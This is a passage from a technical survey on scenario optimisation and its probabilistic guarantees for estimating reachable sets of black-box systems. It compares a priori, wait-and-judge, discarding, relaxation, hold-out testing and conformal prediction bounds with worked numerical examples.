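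Campi and Garatti (2008) illustrate their theorem with 1,650 random points in the plane. The smallest disk around the points has three unknowns, two for the centre and one for the radius, and the theorem gives a confidence of at least $1 - 10^{-5}$ that it contains at least 99% of the probability. The disk problem is not fully supported, because two points far apart can determine the disk. The narrowest strip around the same points, with its width measured vertically, also has three unknowns but is fully supported, so its confidence is exactly the theorem's value, about $1 - 10^{-5}$. Calafiore and Campi's 2006 bound gives a "confidence" of −47.4 for the disk, so it guarantees nothing. Researchers still use the 2008 theorem unchanged, for example in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026).

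### What the theorem assumes

The factor $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$ in the theorem bounds the probability that $N-d$ runs all avoid the region missed by a solution computed from the other $d$ runs, when that region has probability greater than $\alpha$. This bound relies on the runs being independent samples from one distribution, so it would be wrong with active learning, which chooses new runs based on earlier ones.

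The constraints and the objective must be convex in the unknowns, since otherwise there might be more than $d$ support scenarios. Dietrich and colleagues say methods that only test or adjust a finished set do not need convexity, but the guarantees they compare all need independent samples.

Finally, the program must have exactly one solution, and its feasible region must have an interior. The smallest ellipsoid is unique whenever the end states do not all lie in one hyperplane. Where several solutions tie, Campi and Garatti choose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the theorem holds unchanged. If the program may have no solution, as when the end states all lie in a hyperplane, the theorem bounds the probability that a solution exists *and* has $V$ above ε. When no solution exists, the method gives neither a set nor a guarantee.

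### From the sum to a formula

The theorem gives β for a chosen $N$, whereas an analyst usually wants $N$ for a chosen β. A computer can find it by increasing $N$ until the sum drops below β. Before computing anything one can also use an explicit formula, which Alamo and colleagues derive by bounding the sum. Take any number $a \ge 1$ and multiply the term with index $i$ by $a^{d-1-i}$, which cannot make it smaller. Then add the missing terms up to $i = N$. The binomial theorem gives

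$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le a^{d-1}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{a} + 1 - \varepsilon\right)^N.$$

With $a = e$, the right-hand side is at most β if

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d - 1\right).$$

Devonport and Arcak use the same formula with $d$ in place of $d-1$, which adds about 32 runs at ε = 0.05. The table compares the bounds for the exoskeleton's free ellipsoid, with $d = 27$, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

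| Bound | Runs |
|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi, 2005 | 540 billion |
| The 2006 bound | 3,460 |
| Formula with 2/ε, in Campi and colleagues | 1,909 |
| Formula with $d$, in Devonport and Arcak | 1,510 |
| Formula with $d-1$, in Alamo and colleagues | 1,479 |
| Exact sum, Campi and Garatti | 1,390 |

Devonport and Arcak could have saved 120 runs, or about six of their 76 minutes, by solving for the exact value. They could also have kept the 1,510 runs and lowered ε to about 0.046. The difference hardly matters with a fast simulator, but evaluating the sum makes sense on hardware, where each run might take an hour to set up.

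### Why β is cheap and ε is expensive

The next table starts from the same ellipsoid and changes one quantity at a time. The formula is Devonport and Arcak's.

| Changed quantity | $d$ | ε | β | Formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,510 | 1,390 |
| Larger β | 27 | 0.05 | 10⁻³ | 1,073 | 909 |
| Smaller β | 27 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹² | 1,729 | 1,593 |
| Half the ε | 27 | 0.025 | 10⁻⁹ | 3,020 | 2,802 |
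| One fifth of the ε | 27 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 7,550 | 7,037 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid | 12 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,036 | 893 |

By the formula, reducing β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ takes only 437 more runs, whereas halving ε from 0.05 takes 1,510 more. Because β enters the formula through a logarithm, each tenfold reduction adds 73 runs at ε = 0.05, about as many as 2.3 additional unknowns would. Campi and colleagues recommend values of β such as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, and 10⁻²⁰ would need 2,312 runs here.

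The logarithm appears because the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of runs. Suppose the ball with the fixed centre misses 5% of new runs. The engineer will not notice if every sampled run avoided that 5%. Each additional run multiplies the probability of this by 0.95, so it halves about every 14 runs. With 27 unknowns, the failure can go unnoticed even if up to 26 sampled runs land in the missed region, but the probability of this still falls exponentially. Near 1,390 runs, about 21 more halve it.

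Halving ε roughly doubles the number of runs needed, because a region with half the probability catches half as many runs on average. For small ε, the required value of $N\varepsilon$, the average number of runs that land in a region of probability ε, therefore stays roughly constant. With 27 unknowns and β = 10⁻⁹, the exact column of the table gives 69.5 for ε = 0.05, 70.1 for ε = 0.025 and 70.4 for ε = 0.01. With one unknown and the same β, the value is about 20.

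Very small violation levels therefore require a very large number of runs. For ε = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives about 75 million. At three seconds a run, as for the exoskeleton, these would take one processor thread seven years, or a thousand threads just under three days, and the resulting optimisation problem would have 75 million constraints. No choice of shape avoids this, because even a ball with a fixed centre would need more than 20 million runs.

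Reducing the confidence parameter β requires few additional scenarios. This is useful when solving many scenario programs that must all be right, since their failure probabilities can add up. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reduces β with each iteration of an optimisation algorithm, and the number of scenarios grows only mildly.

### How d grows with the state

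For a full ellipsoid, $d$ simplifies to $n(n+3)/2$, compared with $2n$ for an axis-aligned box or ellipsoid. The table shows the number of trajectories given by Devonport and Arcak's formula for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

| States $n$ | $d$, full ellipsoid | Runs | $d$, box | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 814 | 4 | 783 |
| 6 | 27 | 1,510 | 12 | 1,036 |
| 12 | 90 | 3,504 | 24 | 1,416 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 42,579 | 100 | 3,820 |

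With few states, the term $\ln(1/\beta)$ accounts for most of $N$, and the choice of shape hardly matters. In two dimensions this term is 20.7, compared with 5 unknowns for the ellipse and 4 for the box. With 50 states, the unknowns account for almost all of $N$. At three seconds a run, the ellipsoid would then take about 35 hours of simulation on one thread, and the box a little over three. Fitting a separate ellipsoid for every step of a trajectory in one program further multiplies the number of unknowns $d$ by the number of steps.

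All these numbers allow for the worst case, in which the solution depends on as many runs as it has unknowns. A six-dimensional ellipsoid has 27 unknowns, but as few as seven points can determine it. By the leave-one-out argument, the average violation probability is the average number of support scenarios divided by $N+1$, so the miss rates of Devonport and Arcak's three free ellipsoids, 0.29% to 0.73%, would be typical of ellipsoids with roughly 4 to 11 support scenarios. The analyst can count the support scenarios only after the optimisation, and can then use the count to calculate a tighter bound. The toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) automates this calculation.

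## What can be concluded after the program has been solved?

The 2008 theorem bounds $V$ before the analyst draws any runs. Campi and Garatti (2016) proved in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* that the number of support scenarios found after solving the program also gives a valid bound, usually a tighter one.

### Reading ε from the count

The analyst fixes $N$ and β, draws the runs, solves the program and counts the support scenarios. If there are $s$ of them, the claim is that $V \le \varepsilon(s)$. For each possible count $k$, the bound is $\varepsilon(k) = 1 - t$, where $t$ is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

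$$\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{m=k}^{N}\binom{m}{k}t^{m-k} = \binom{N}{k}t^{N-k}.$$

Campi and Garatti's theorem states that $P^N\{V > \varepsilon(s)\} \le \beta$. A computer finds $t$ by repeatedly halving an interval. For very small β, a simpler equation gives practically the same answer:

$$(k+1)\binom{N+1}{k+1}\varepsilon^{k+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k} = \beta.$$

For the exoskeleton's free ellipsoid (1,510 runs, 27 unknowns, β = 10⁻⁹), the a priori bound is 4.61%. With 11 support scenarios, about the most that the measured miss rates suggest, the equation gives a bound of 3.28%. The last column of the table shows a bound for non-convex programs, explained below.

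| Support scenarios | ε(k), wait-and-judge | General non-convex bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.76% | 4.60% |
| 11 | 3.28% | 5.89% |
| 22 | 4.56% | 9.01% |
| 27 | 5.09% | 10.28% |

With 23 or more support scenarios, the wait-and-judge bound is slightly worse than the a priori bound. No valid method can improve on the a priori bound for every number of support scenarios, because that bound is exact for fully supported programs. An analyst who quotes whichever bound turns out smaller must allow for a total failure probability of 2β, since either bound could fail.

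The proof replaces the single distribution $F$ of the fully supported case with one function $F_k$ for each count $k$. $F_k(v)$ is the probability that, in a sample of only $k$ runs, all $k$ are support scenarios and the solution has a violation probability of at most $v$. For a sample of any size $m$, the probabilities of all possible counts add up to 1:

$$\sum_{k}\binom{m}{k}\int_0^1(1-v)^{m-k}\,dF_k(v) = 1.$$

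These equations no longer determine the $F_k$, but they are enough for a bound. The probability of a wrong claim is

$$\sum_k\binom{N}{k}\int_{v>\varepsilon(k)}(1-v)^{N-k}\,dF_k(v).$$

Campi and Garatti choose $\varepsilon(k)$ so that, for every $v$ above it, $\binom{N}{k}(1-v)^{N-k}$ is less than $\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{m=k}^{N}\binom{m}{k}(1-v)^{m-k}$. Replacing the smaller expression with the larger one bounds the probability of a wrong claim by $\frac{\beta}{N+1}$ times the sum of the left-hand sides of the equations for $m = 0, \dots, N$. Each of these $N+1$ left-hand sides equals 1, so the bound is β.

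The improvement is largest when the program has many unknowns. Campi and Garatti fitted the smallest ball around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, which takes 101 unknowns. At β = 10⁻⁶ the a priori bound is 15.17%. They found 28 points on the surface of the ball, which lowers the bound to 6.71%. Since they had generated the points themselves, they could work out the true value, 3.67%. In 500 repetitions the number of points on the surface ranged from 20 to 43, and $V$ never exceeded its bound.

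If it had been known in advance that there would always be 28 support scenarios, the bound would have been 5.97%. A bound that relies on the number observed after solving must be somewhat looser. Campi and Garatti construct a program with two unknowns in which a share $p$ of all runs are of a particular type. If the solution has a single support scenario, the sample contained at most one run of that type, and the solution violates nearly all other such runs. With $p$ = 5% and 1,000 runs, the probability of such a sample is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, which is 54 times the limit given by the formula for a program with one unknown.

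The same program shows that β is not the probability of error *given* the observed count. Whenever its solution has one support scenario, $V$ is at least $p$, so any claimed upper bound on $V$ below $p$ is wrong. The theorem still holds because such samples almost never occur.

### Programs that are not convex

Convexity limits the number of support scenarios to $d$ and makes *non-degeneracy* a mild assumption. A program is non-degenerate if, with probability 1, the support scenarios alone give the same solution as the full sample. In non-convex programs, there can be more than $d$ support scenarios, and non-degeneracy can be a strong assumption.

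A simple example of degeneracy is an estimate made up of every grid cell that contains a sampled end state. If each occupied cell contains at least two end states, deleting any one run leaves the estimate unchanged. The program then has no support scenarios, although the estimate depends on the data. The relevant quantity is the *complexity*, the smallest number of runs that reproduce the solution on their own. Here it equals the number of occupied cells, because any one run from each cell is enough. According to *The risk of making decisions from data* (Garatti and Campi, 2021), degeneracy is almost the rule for worst-case optimisation with a non-convex cost.

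Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, proved a bound that needs neither convexity nor non-degeneracy. They assume only that the solution satisfies the constraints of all sampled runs. Their proof is short. Pick any $k$ of the $N$ runs and compute the solution from those alone. If its violation probability is above $\varepsilon(k)$, the other $N-k$ runs all satisfy it with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-k}$. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to pick the runs, so the probability of a wrong claim is at most

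$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-k}.$$

Dividing β equally among the $N$ terms gives

$$\varepsilon(k) = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

One test was to steer an uncertain two-state system towards the origin in eight steps, using whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. The program looked for the input sequence that kept the end states of 1,000 sampled versions of the system in the smallest box around the origin. For programs of this kind, the best known a priori limit is 511 support scenarios, which is far too many for a useful guarantee. After solving, only three of the sampled versions were found to determine the solution, so with β = 10⁻⁶ a new version ends outside the box with probability at most 3.9%. Across 100 repetitions, the number of support scenarios stayed between 3 and 7, and the bound on this probability held every time.

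The bound is loose because it adds up the probabilities for all the subsets as if they never overlapped. For the exoskeleton with 11 support scenarios, it gives 5.89%, which is worse than the a priori bound of 4.61%. In 2021 Garatti and Campi proved that the wait-and-judge equation does not require non-degeneracy if $N$ replaces $N+1$ and the last term of the sum is dropped. These changes leave the wait-and-judge column of the table the same to three digits. For the steering problem, the bound falls from 3.9% to 2.5%. Garatti and Campi (2024) develop the result into a general theory of data-based decisions in *Non-convex scenario optimization*.

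Their theorem requires *consistency* instead. The order of the runs must not matter, adding a run that the solution satisfies must leave the solution unchanged, and adding a run that it violates must change it. The smallest set of a given shape containing the end states meets these conditions, provided a fixed rule breaks any ties.

The analyst usually learns ε only after solving the program, so these theorems can't be used to choose the number of runs in advance. Some structured programs are exceptions. *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, by Gallo, Falsone and colleagues, bounds the complexity before solving when each constraint separates the unknowns from the random quantities. The constraints of a box, such as "the first coordinate is at most $u_1$", have this form. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*,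 by Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), derives guarantees for both before and after solving when the uncertainty enters as an added term.

### What the counting costs

In a convex program, only the runs on the boundary can be support scenarios. The exoskeleton ellipsoid normally has at most 27 runs on its boundary. Removing each in turn and refitting takes about 11 minutes at 23.6 seconds a fit, compared with 76 minutes for the simulation.

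For a non-convex program, finding a small subset of runs that gives the same solution may require solving the program again for every run. Campi and colleagues give a greedy procedure that deletes one run at a time, solves again, and puts the run back only if the solution changed. With 1,510 runs and 23.6 seconds per solve, this would take about ten hours, though the programs usually shrink as runs are removed. The procedure may miss the smallest subset, but a larger one that reproduces the solution still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

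In a degenerate program, the count of support scenarios can be too low if each deleted run is restored before the next is deleted, as happens for grid cells with two runs each. The resulting ε would then be too small. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, counted support scenarios this way after fitting a set built from two smooth bumps to 1,000 end states of a chaotic oscillator. Fitting and counting took about seven minutes on ten threads, and 22 minutes with 3,000 runs.

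"Scenario optimisation for estimating the reachable sets of black-box dynamical systems" reports 19 support scenarios and a bound of ε = 0.1182 at β = 10⁻⁹, but its formula gives 0.1146 for 19 support scenarios and 0.1182 for 20. If the count of 19 is right, Garatti and Campi's equation gives 0.063, so using their theorem nearly halves the bound without further simulation.

Their algorithm also adds runs and solves again until ε is small enough, so the failure probabilities of the rounds add up. At β = 10⁻⁹ the total is still negligible.

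### Dropping runs on purpose

A single outlying run can make the fitted ellipsoid much larger. *Sampling and discarding* lets the analyst drop $r$ runs after seeing them and fit the set to the rest, which gives a smaller set but a weaker guarantee.

The price follows from the distribution of $V$ for fully supported programs. Choose $r$ runs to drop and fit the set to the other $N-r$. Its violation probability has the density $d\binom{N-r}{d}v^{d-1}(1-v)^{N-r-d}$. If its value is $v$, the dropped runs all lie outside the set with probability $v^r$. Multiply the two, integrate from ε to 1, and add the results for all $\binom{N}{r}$ choices of runs. This gives the inequality that Campi and Garatti published in 2011:

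$$P^N\{V>\varepsilon\} \le \binom{r+d-1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $r = 0$, where $r$ is the number of dropped runs, the result reduces to the a priori theorem. The analyst must fix $r$ beforehand but may use any rule to choose which runs to drop, because the sum covers every choice. The final set must exclude all the dropped runs. Dropping runs one at a time can break this condition if the set shifts and comes to include a run dropped earlier.

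Suppose the exoskeleton's engineers want to drop ten runs and keep ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. They then need about 2,280 runs instead of 1,390. The sum has 37 terms instead of 27, which accounts for about 300 of the additional runs. The sum is also multiplied by 254,186,856 because the engineers can choose which runs to drop, and this factor accounts for nearly 600 more. If they keep to 1,510 runs, the guaranteed ε rises from 4.6% to 7.5%.

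There are about 10²⁵ ways to drop ten runs out of 1,510, which is too many to try. A practical rule is to drop the support scenario whose removal shrinks the set most, refit the set, and repeat.

With one unknown, the factor is 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. An engineer who fits a ball with a fixed centre and ignores the ten farthest end states needs 856 runs, compared with 405 when nothing is dropped. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization: Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation* (Calafiore, 2026) uses the one-unknown case to connect discarding with conformal prediction. It also shows that the average violation probability is at most $(r+d)/(N+1)$. The leave-one-out argument still applies, but a new run can now also fall outside the set because it would have been one of the dropped runs. For the exoskeleton with ten dropped runs, the average is at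 most 2.4%, compared with 1.8% without discarding.

### Putting a price on the runs left outside

*Relaxation* leaves the choice of runs to the solver. Each trajectory $i$ gets a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$, the amount by which it may stick out of the set, and the analyst sets a penalty ρ per unit of slack. Pantazis and Chong write the program for a whole tube as

$$\min_{\theta,\ \xi\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T}\Big[S_k(\theta_k) + \rho\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_k\, g_k(x_k^{(i)},\theta_k)\le\xi_i,\quad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

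Here $S_k$ is a size proxy such as the radius, and $g_k$ is positive when the state at step $k$ lies outside the set for that step. Each trajectory has a single slack, equal to its largest constraint violation over all steps. Because the penalty is inside the sum over steps, its effective weight is $(T+1)\rho$, which is 26ρ for a horizon of 25. Comparisons of ρ across horizons need to correct for this factor.

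When we fit an interval from $-a$ to $a$ by minimising $a + \rho\sum_i\xi_i$, ρ determines how many runs stay outside it. We can see this with 1,510 runs of the earlier system, whose end state is the sum of 12 disturbances, each uniform between −1 and 1. Increasing $a$ slightly raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by ρ times that amount for each run still outside. The solver therefore widens the interval until fewer than $1/\rho$ runs remain outside. With ρ = 0.095, $1/\rho$ is about 10.5, so ten runs stay outside and an eleventh lies exactly on the edge. Any ρ above 1 keeps every run inside.

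For relaxed programs the complexity is the number of trajectories outside the set plus the number on its boundary. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* studies $V$ jointly with the complexity and gives bounds on both sides. Campi and Garatti worked out the theory for relaxed programs in 2021, and Pantazis and Chong apply it to tubes. For complexity $k$, one solves

$$\binom{N}{k}t^{N-k} = \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{i-k} + \frac{\beta}{6N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{4N}\binom{i}{k}t^{i-k}.$$

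The equation has two roots, $t_1 \le t_2$. With confidence $1-\beta$, $V$ lies between $1-t_2$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $1-t_1$. For the interval, with β = 10⁻⁹, this gives:

| ρ | Runs outside | Complexity | Typical half-width $a$ | Lower bound on $V$ | Upper bound on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6.7 | 0 | 1.84% |
| 0.095 | 10 | 11 | 5.3 | 0 | 3.34% |
| 0.0198 | 50 | 51 | 4.2 | 1.12% | 7.54% |

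Leaving out 50 of the 1,510 runs shortens the interval by more than a third. The lower bound stays at zero until the complexity reaches about 18. Once it is positive, the set misses at least that share of trajectories, and an analyst who needs better coverage has to raise ρ. An engineer who had decided beforehand to drop exactly 50 runs could have claimed 6.9% instead of 7.54%.

When the complexity is $N$, Pantazis and Chong's printed rule sets the lower bound to 1 and uses the root to compute the upper bound, which is then below 1. The rule should set the upper bound to 1 and use the root to compute the lower bound.

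The best ρ isn't known in advance, so analysts try several values and compare the size of each estimated set with its guaranteed coverage. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, note that the total failure probability for $M$ attempts is $M\beta$. With 100 values of ρ, setting β = 10⁻¹¹ for each keeps the total at 10⁻⁹ and raises the 3.34% in the table to about 3.7%. Garatti and Campi also bound the probability that a new run comes within a given distance of the boundary, which shows how much margin a typical trajectory has.

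### When runs pile up on the boundary

The two-sided bound requires *non-accumulation*, which means that for every candidate set, a new trajectory has zero probability of exactly touching the boundary. This holds when the states vary continuously, but not when many runs end in exactly the same place, as can happen when a cart rolls into a wall, a valve opens fully or a sensor rounds its readings.

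Suppose all 1,510 carts in a test stop at a wall one metre from the start. The fitted interval ends at the wall, so all the runs lie on its boundary and the complexity is 1,510. The equation gives a lower bound of about 98% on the violation probability $V$, but $V$ is zero because every future cart will also stop at the wall.

An analyst who doubts the assumption can still use the upper bound, but not the lower one. Garatti and Campi prove the upper bound for relaxed programs without assuming anything about convexity or accumulation, as long as a solution exists. They define the complexity as the number of runs outside the set plus the fewest others needed to reproduce the solution. For the carts, one run is enough, and the bound is 1.8%. Since finding the smallest such group can be slow, they suggest going once through the runs that are not outside the set and deleting each one that does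 not affect the solution. The number of runs left is at least the complexity, so the bound stays valid.

Pantazis and Chong use the same approach in a later paper on estimating states from noisy sensors. They check that their relaxed program is consistent, so they do not need to assume non-degeneracy.

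## Is it better to keep some trajectories for testing?

Every bound so far comes from the same runs that shaped the set, so each needs a theorem about how the fitting works. Hold-out testing needs no such theorem. The analyst fits a set to $N$ runs by any method, then draws $M$ fresh runs and counts how many end outside it. Because the set is already fixed, each test run independently ends outside it with the same unknown probability $V$.

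### From a count to a bound

Suppose $k$ of the $M$ test runs end outside. If the violation probability were $v$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would be

$$\mathrm{Bin}(k,M,v) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{M}{j}v^j(1-v)^{M-j}.$$

This chance falls as $v$ rises. The hold-out bound ε is the largest $v$ for which the chance is at least β. Finding that value is called *binomial tail inversion*, and a computer does it by repeatedly halving an interval.

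To prove the bound, let $V$ be the true violation probability. The bound is too low only if the count $k$ is so small that $\mathrm{Bin}(k,M,V) < \beta$. Let $k^*$ be the largest such count. The bound is therefore too low only if there are at most $k^*$ violations, which happens with probability $\mathrm{Bin}(k^*,M,V) < \beta$. The proof does not depend on the number of unknowns, the shape of the set or convexity. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged machine-learning researchers to report their results with a test-set bound, and Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues adapted that bound to reachable sets.

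When no test run ends outside, the sum has one term, and $(1-v)^M = \beta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = 1-\beta^{1/M} = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{M}\right) \le \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{M},$$

because $1-\exp(-x)$ never exceeds $x$. With β = 10⁻⁹ and 1,500 clean test runs, ε is just under 0.014. A guarantee of 5% takes 405 clean test runs, the same number as for the ball with a fixed centre, whatever the dimension of the state.

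Now suppose two of the 1,500 test runs end outside. The equation becomes

$$(1-v)^{1500} + 1500\,v(1-v)^{1499} + 1{,}124{,}250\,v^2(1-v)^{1498} = 10^{-9},$$

and its solution is $v$ = 0.0176. At that value the last term accounts for 93% of the total. The measured violation rate is 0.13%, so the bound is about 13 times as high, which is the price of a confidence of 10⁻⁹ with so few violations.

The gap closes as $M$ grows. In the exoskeleton study, about 336 of the 46,052 test runs ended outside the worst of the three free ellipsoids. Applying binomial tail inversion to this count gives a bound of about 1.0% at β = 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.73% at β = 10⁻⁴ from Devonport and Arcak's test formula.

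### The oscillator and the quadrotor

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues compared hold-out testing with wait-and-judge on two systems, using 3,000 runs in total and β = 10⁻⁹ each time. The Duffing oscillator has two states, starts in a box of side 0.1 and runs until time 100. By then its chaotic motion has spread the end states over a curved region. The quadrotor model has six states, and its thrust and desired angle are random but constant during each five-second run. Each estimated reachable set consists of the points where a sum of smooth bumps (two for the oscillator, three for the quadrotor) exceeds a threshold. A non-convex program minimises the bumps' widths. The table shows seven of the nine splits they tried, and the bound ε for each system.

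| Fitting runs $N$ | Test runs $M$ | ε, oscillator | ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 3,000 (wait-and-judge) | none | 0.035 | 0.051 |

A set fitted to ten runs is far too small and misses most of the test runs. Testing on only ten runs gives a very weak guarantee, since ε is 0.874 even if the set contains all ten. Between these extremes, ε changes fairly slowly, so a split near the middle is a sensible default.

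The hold-out method was much faster than wait-and-judge. Each hold-out calculation took 10 to 15 seconds for the oscillator and 35 to 50 seconds for the quadrotor, including simulating the test runs. Wait-and-judge, with its 3,000 refits, took 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadrotor.

The best bounds in the table, 0.018 (two violations in 1,500 test runs) and 0.019 (seven in 2,000), need a small correction because they were selected from nine splits. The failure probabilities of the nine attempts add up, as they do when trying several values of a relaxation penalty, so each split should use β/9. This raises the two bounds to about 0.019 and 0.020. Alternatively, one can keep the original bounds and accept a total failure probability of 9 × 10⁻⁹. An analyst who picks the split before looking at any result doesn't need the correction.

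The same caution applies to refitting until a test comes out well. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) analyses a scheme of this type, in which a design passes if the share of violations in a batch of fresh samples is at most a chosen level. Its a priori analysis accounts for the repetition, whereas the plain hold-out theorem covers only one test of one set.

It is harder to say how much of the gain in ε comes from testing. The wait-and-judge figures of 0.035 and 0.051 are about what the looser formula of Campi, Garatti and Ramponi gives for 12 and 22 support scenarios. If they were computed with that formula, Garatti and Campi's later equation lowers them to about 0.017 and 0.023 for the same counts. The two methods would then give similar values of ε, with wait-and-judge slightly lower on the oscillator and hold-out testing lower on the quadrotor. Their running times would still differ.

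Hold-out testing has one drawback that wait-and-judge lacks, as Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can guarantee in advance that every test run will end inside the set. An engineer who doesn't want known violations on record can enlarge the set to include them. The old bound still holds, because enlarging the set can't raise its violation probability, but the engineer can't validly recalculate the bound as if $k$ had been zero. If the engineer refits the set from scratch, the old bound may not hold, because the new set need not contain the old one.

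### Conformal prediction: moving the boundary

*Split conformal prediction* adjusts the set's boundary to reach a coverage chosen in advance, whereas hold-out testing estimates the coverage of a fixed set. Suppose an analyst has fitted an ellipsoid $\|Az-b\| \le 1$ and draws $K$ fresh *calibration* runs. Run $i$ has the score $c_i = \|Az_i-b\|$, which is below 1 inside the ellipsoid and above 1 outside. The analyst discards the $r$ largest scores and uses the largest remaining score, $q$, as the new radius. The calibrated set $\|Az-b\| \le q$ has the same centre and proportions as the original ellipsoid but a different size.

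O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that this is a scenario program with one unknown:

$$\min_q\ q \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i \le q \ \text{ for all but the } r \text{ largest scores.}$$

The matrix $A$ and vector $b$ are constants here, because other runs determined them. The program always has exactly one support scenario, and every discarded run lies outside the final set, so the bounds for discarding hold with equality. If the scores vary continuously,

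$$P^K\{V > \varepsilon\} = \sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{K}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{K-i}, \qquad E[V] = \frac{r+1}{K+1}.$$

Calafiore derives the same law directly from the ranking of the scores. The sum on the left is $\mathrm{Bin}(r,K,\varepsilon)$, the same expression as in hold-out testing. Hold-out testing fixes the set first and leaves the count random, whereas conformal prediction does the reverse.

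Control engineers already had a similar idea, called probabilistic scaling. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) fixes the centre and shape of a set of candidate designs, then uses fresh samples only to choose the scale, and may discard some of them.

### Average coverage and the coverage one gets

Most users of conformal prediction quote the average violation probability. They choose a target α, set $r+1 = \lfloor\alpha(K+1)\rfloor$, and conclude that a new run falls outside the estimated set with probability at most α. With α = 0.05 and K = 1,047 calibration runs, they ignore the r = 51 largest scores, and the average violation probability is 52/1,048, or 4.96%.

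As with scenario programs, an unlucky sample can give a bad set even when the average is good. By the formula above, a single calibrated set has $V$ above 5% about 46% of the time, and at β = 10⁻⁹ the analyst can guarantee only that $V$ is at most 10%. To guarantee $V$ ≤ 5% at that confidence, the analyst can ignore only 15 scores instead of 51, which lowers the average violation probability to about 1.5%. Statisticians call this stronger guarantee, which bounds $V$ for a single calibrated set with high confidence, *training-conditional* or *calibration-conditional* coverage. It is comparable with the guarantee that ε and β express in scenario optimisation.

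The average has the advantage of requiring only *exchangeable* data, as Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*. Data are exchangeable if reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution. The conditional statement needs independent runs from one distribution.

### Which set does the guarantee describe?

Conformal prediction changes the set, so its guarantee applies to the changed set. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several safety studies overlooked this, including one by Chilakamarri and colleagues on black-box reachability. Those studies used a conformal guarantee to determine how likely a given system was to fail.

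Their counterexample uses two calibration runs and scores an unsafe run 1 and a safe run 0. For a suitable setting, the conformal set is the whole space if both runs are unsafe and the safe region otherwise. The theorem then guarantees, for instance, that the set contains at least 10% of the probability with confidence at least 0.81. Suppose the true chance of an unsafe run is 95%. Both calibration runs are unsafe in about 90% of cases, and the set is then the whole space, which trivially contains at least 10%. In the remaining cases the set is the safe region, which contains only 5%. The guarantee therefore holds, but whenever the method returns the safe region, it is wrong to conclude that the system is safe at least 10% of the time.

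The binomial interval, which hold-out testing uses, is therefore the right tool for a fixed set or controller. Conformal prediction suits an analyst who is willing to let the set change.

### When the count is not fixed in advance

Conformal prediction also requires the analyst to choose $r$ before seeing the scores. Coppola and Mazo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, and Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak criticise Lin and Bansal's 2024 study of neural reachable tubes for setting $r$ based on the violations observed.

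Making the guarantee hold for every possible count at once repairs the procedure. There are $K+1$ possible counts, from 0 to $K$, so each gets a failure probability of β/($K$+1), and the total is at most β. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak measured how much this loosens the bound. They fitted ellipsoids to 1,500 end states of the Duffing oscillator, tested them on fresh runs, and averaged over 50 trials at β = 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 test runs, hold-out testing gave ε = 0.0226 and the repaired conformal method gave 0.0280. With 15,000 test runs, the values were 0.0073 and 0.0084. The volumes were practically the same, 19.5 for the untouched ellipsoid and between 19.1 and 19.7 for the conformal sets. The increase in ε is modest because ε depends on β logarithmically, but hold-out testing avoids it because its set does not depend on the count.

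The paper's comparison between conformal prediction and scenario optimisation is less reliable. Its Proposition 1 offers a closed formula for the ε at which the two methods coincide, with $S$ samples each:

$$\varepsilon = 1 + S\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta} - \sqrt{\left(1+S\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2-1}.$$
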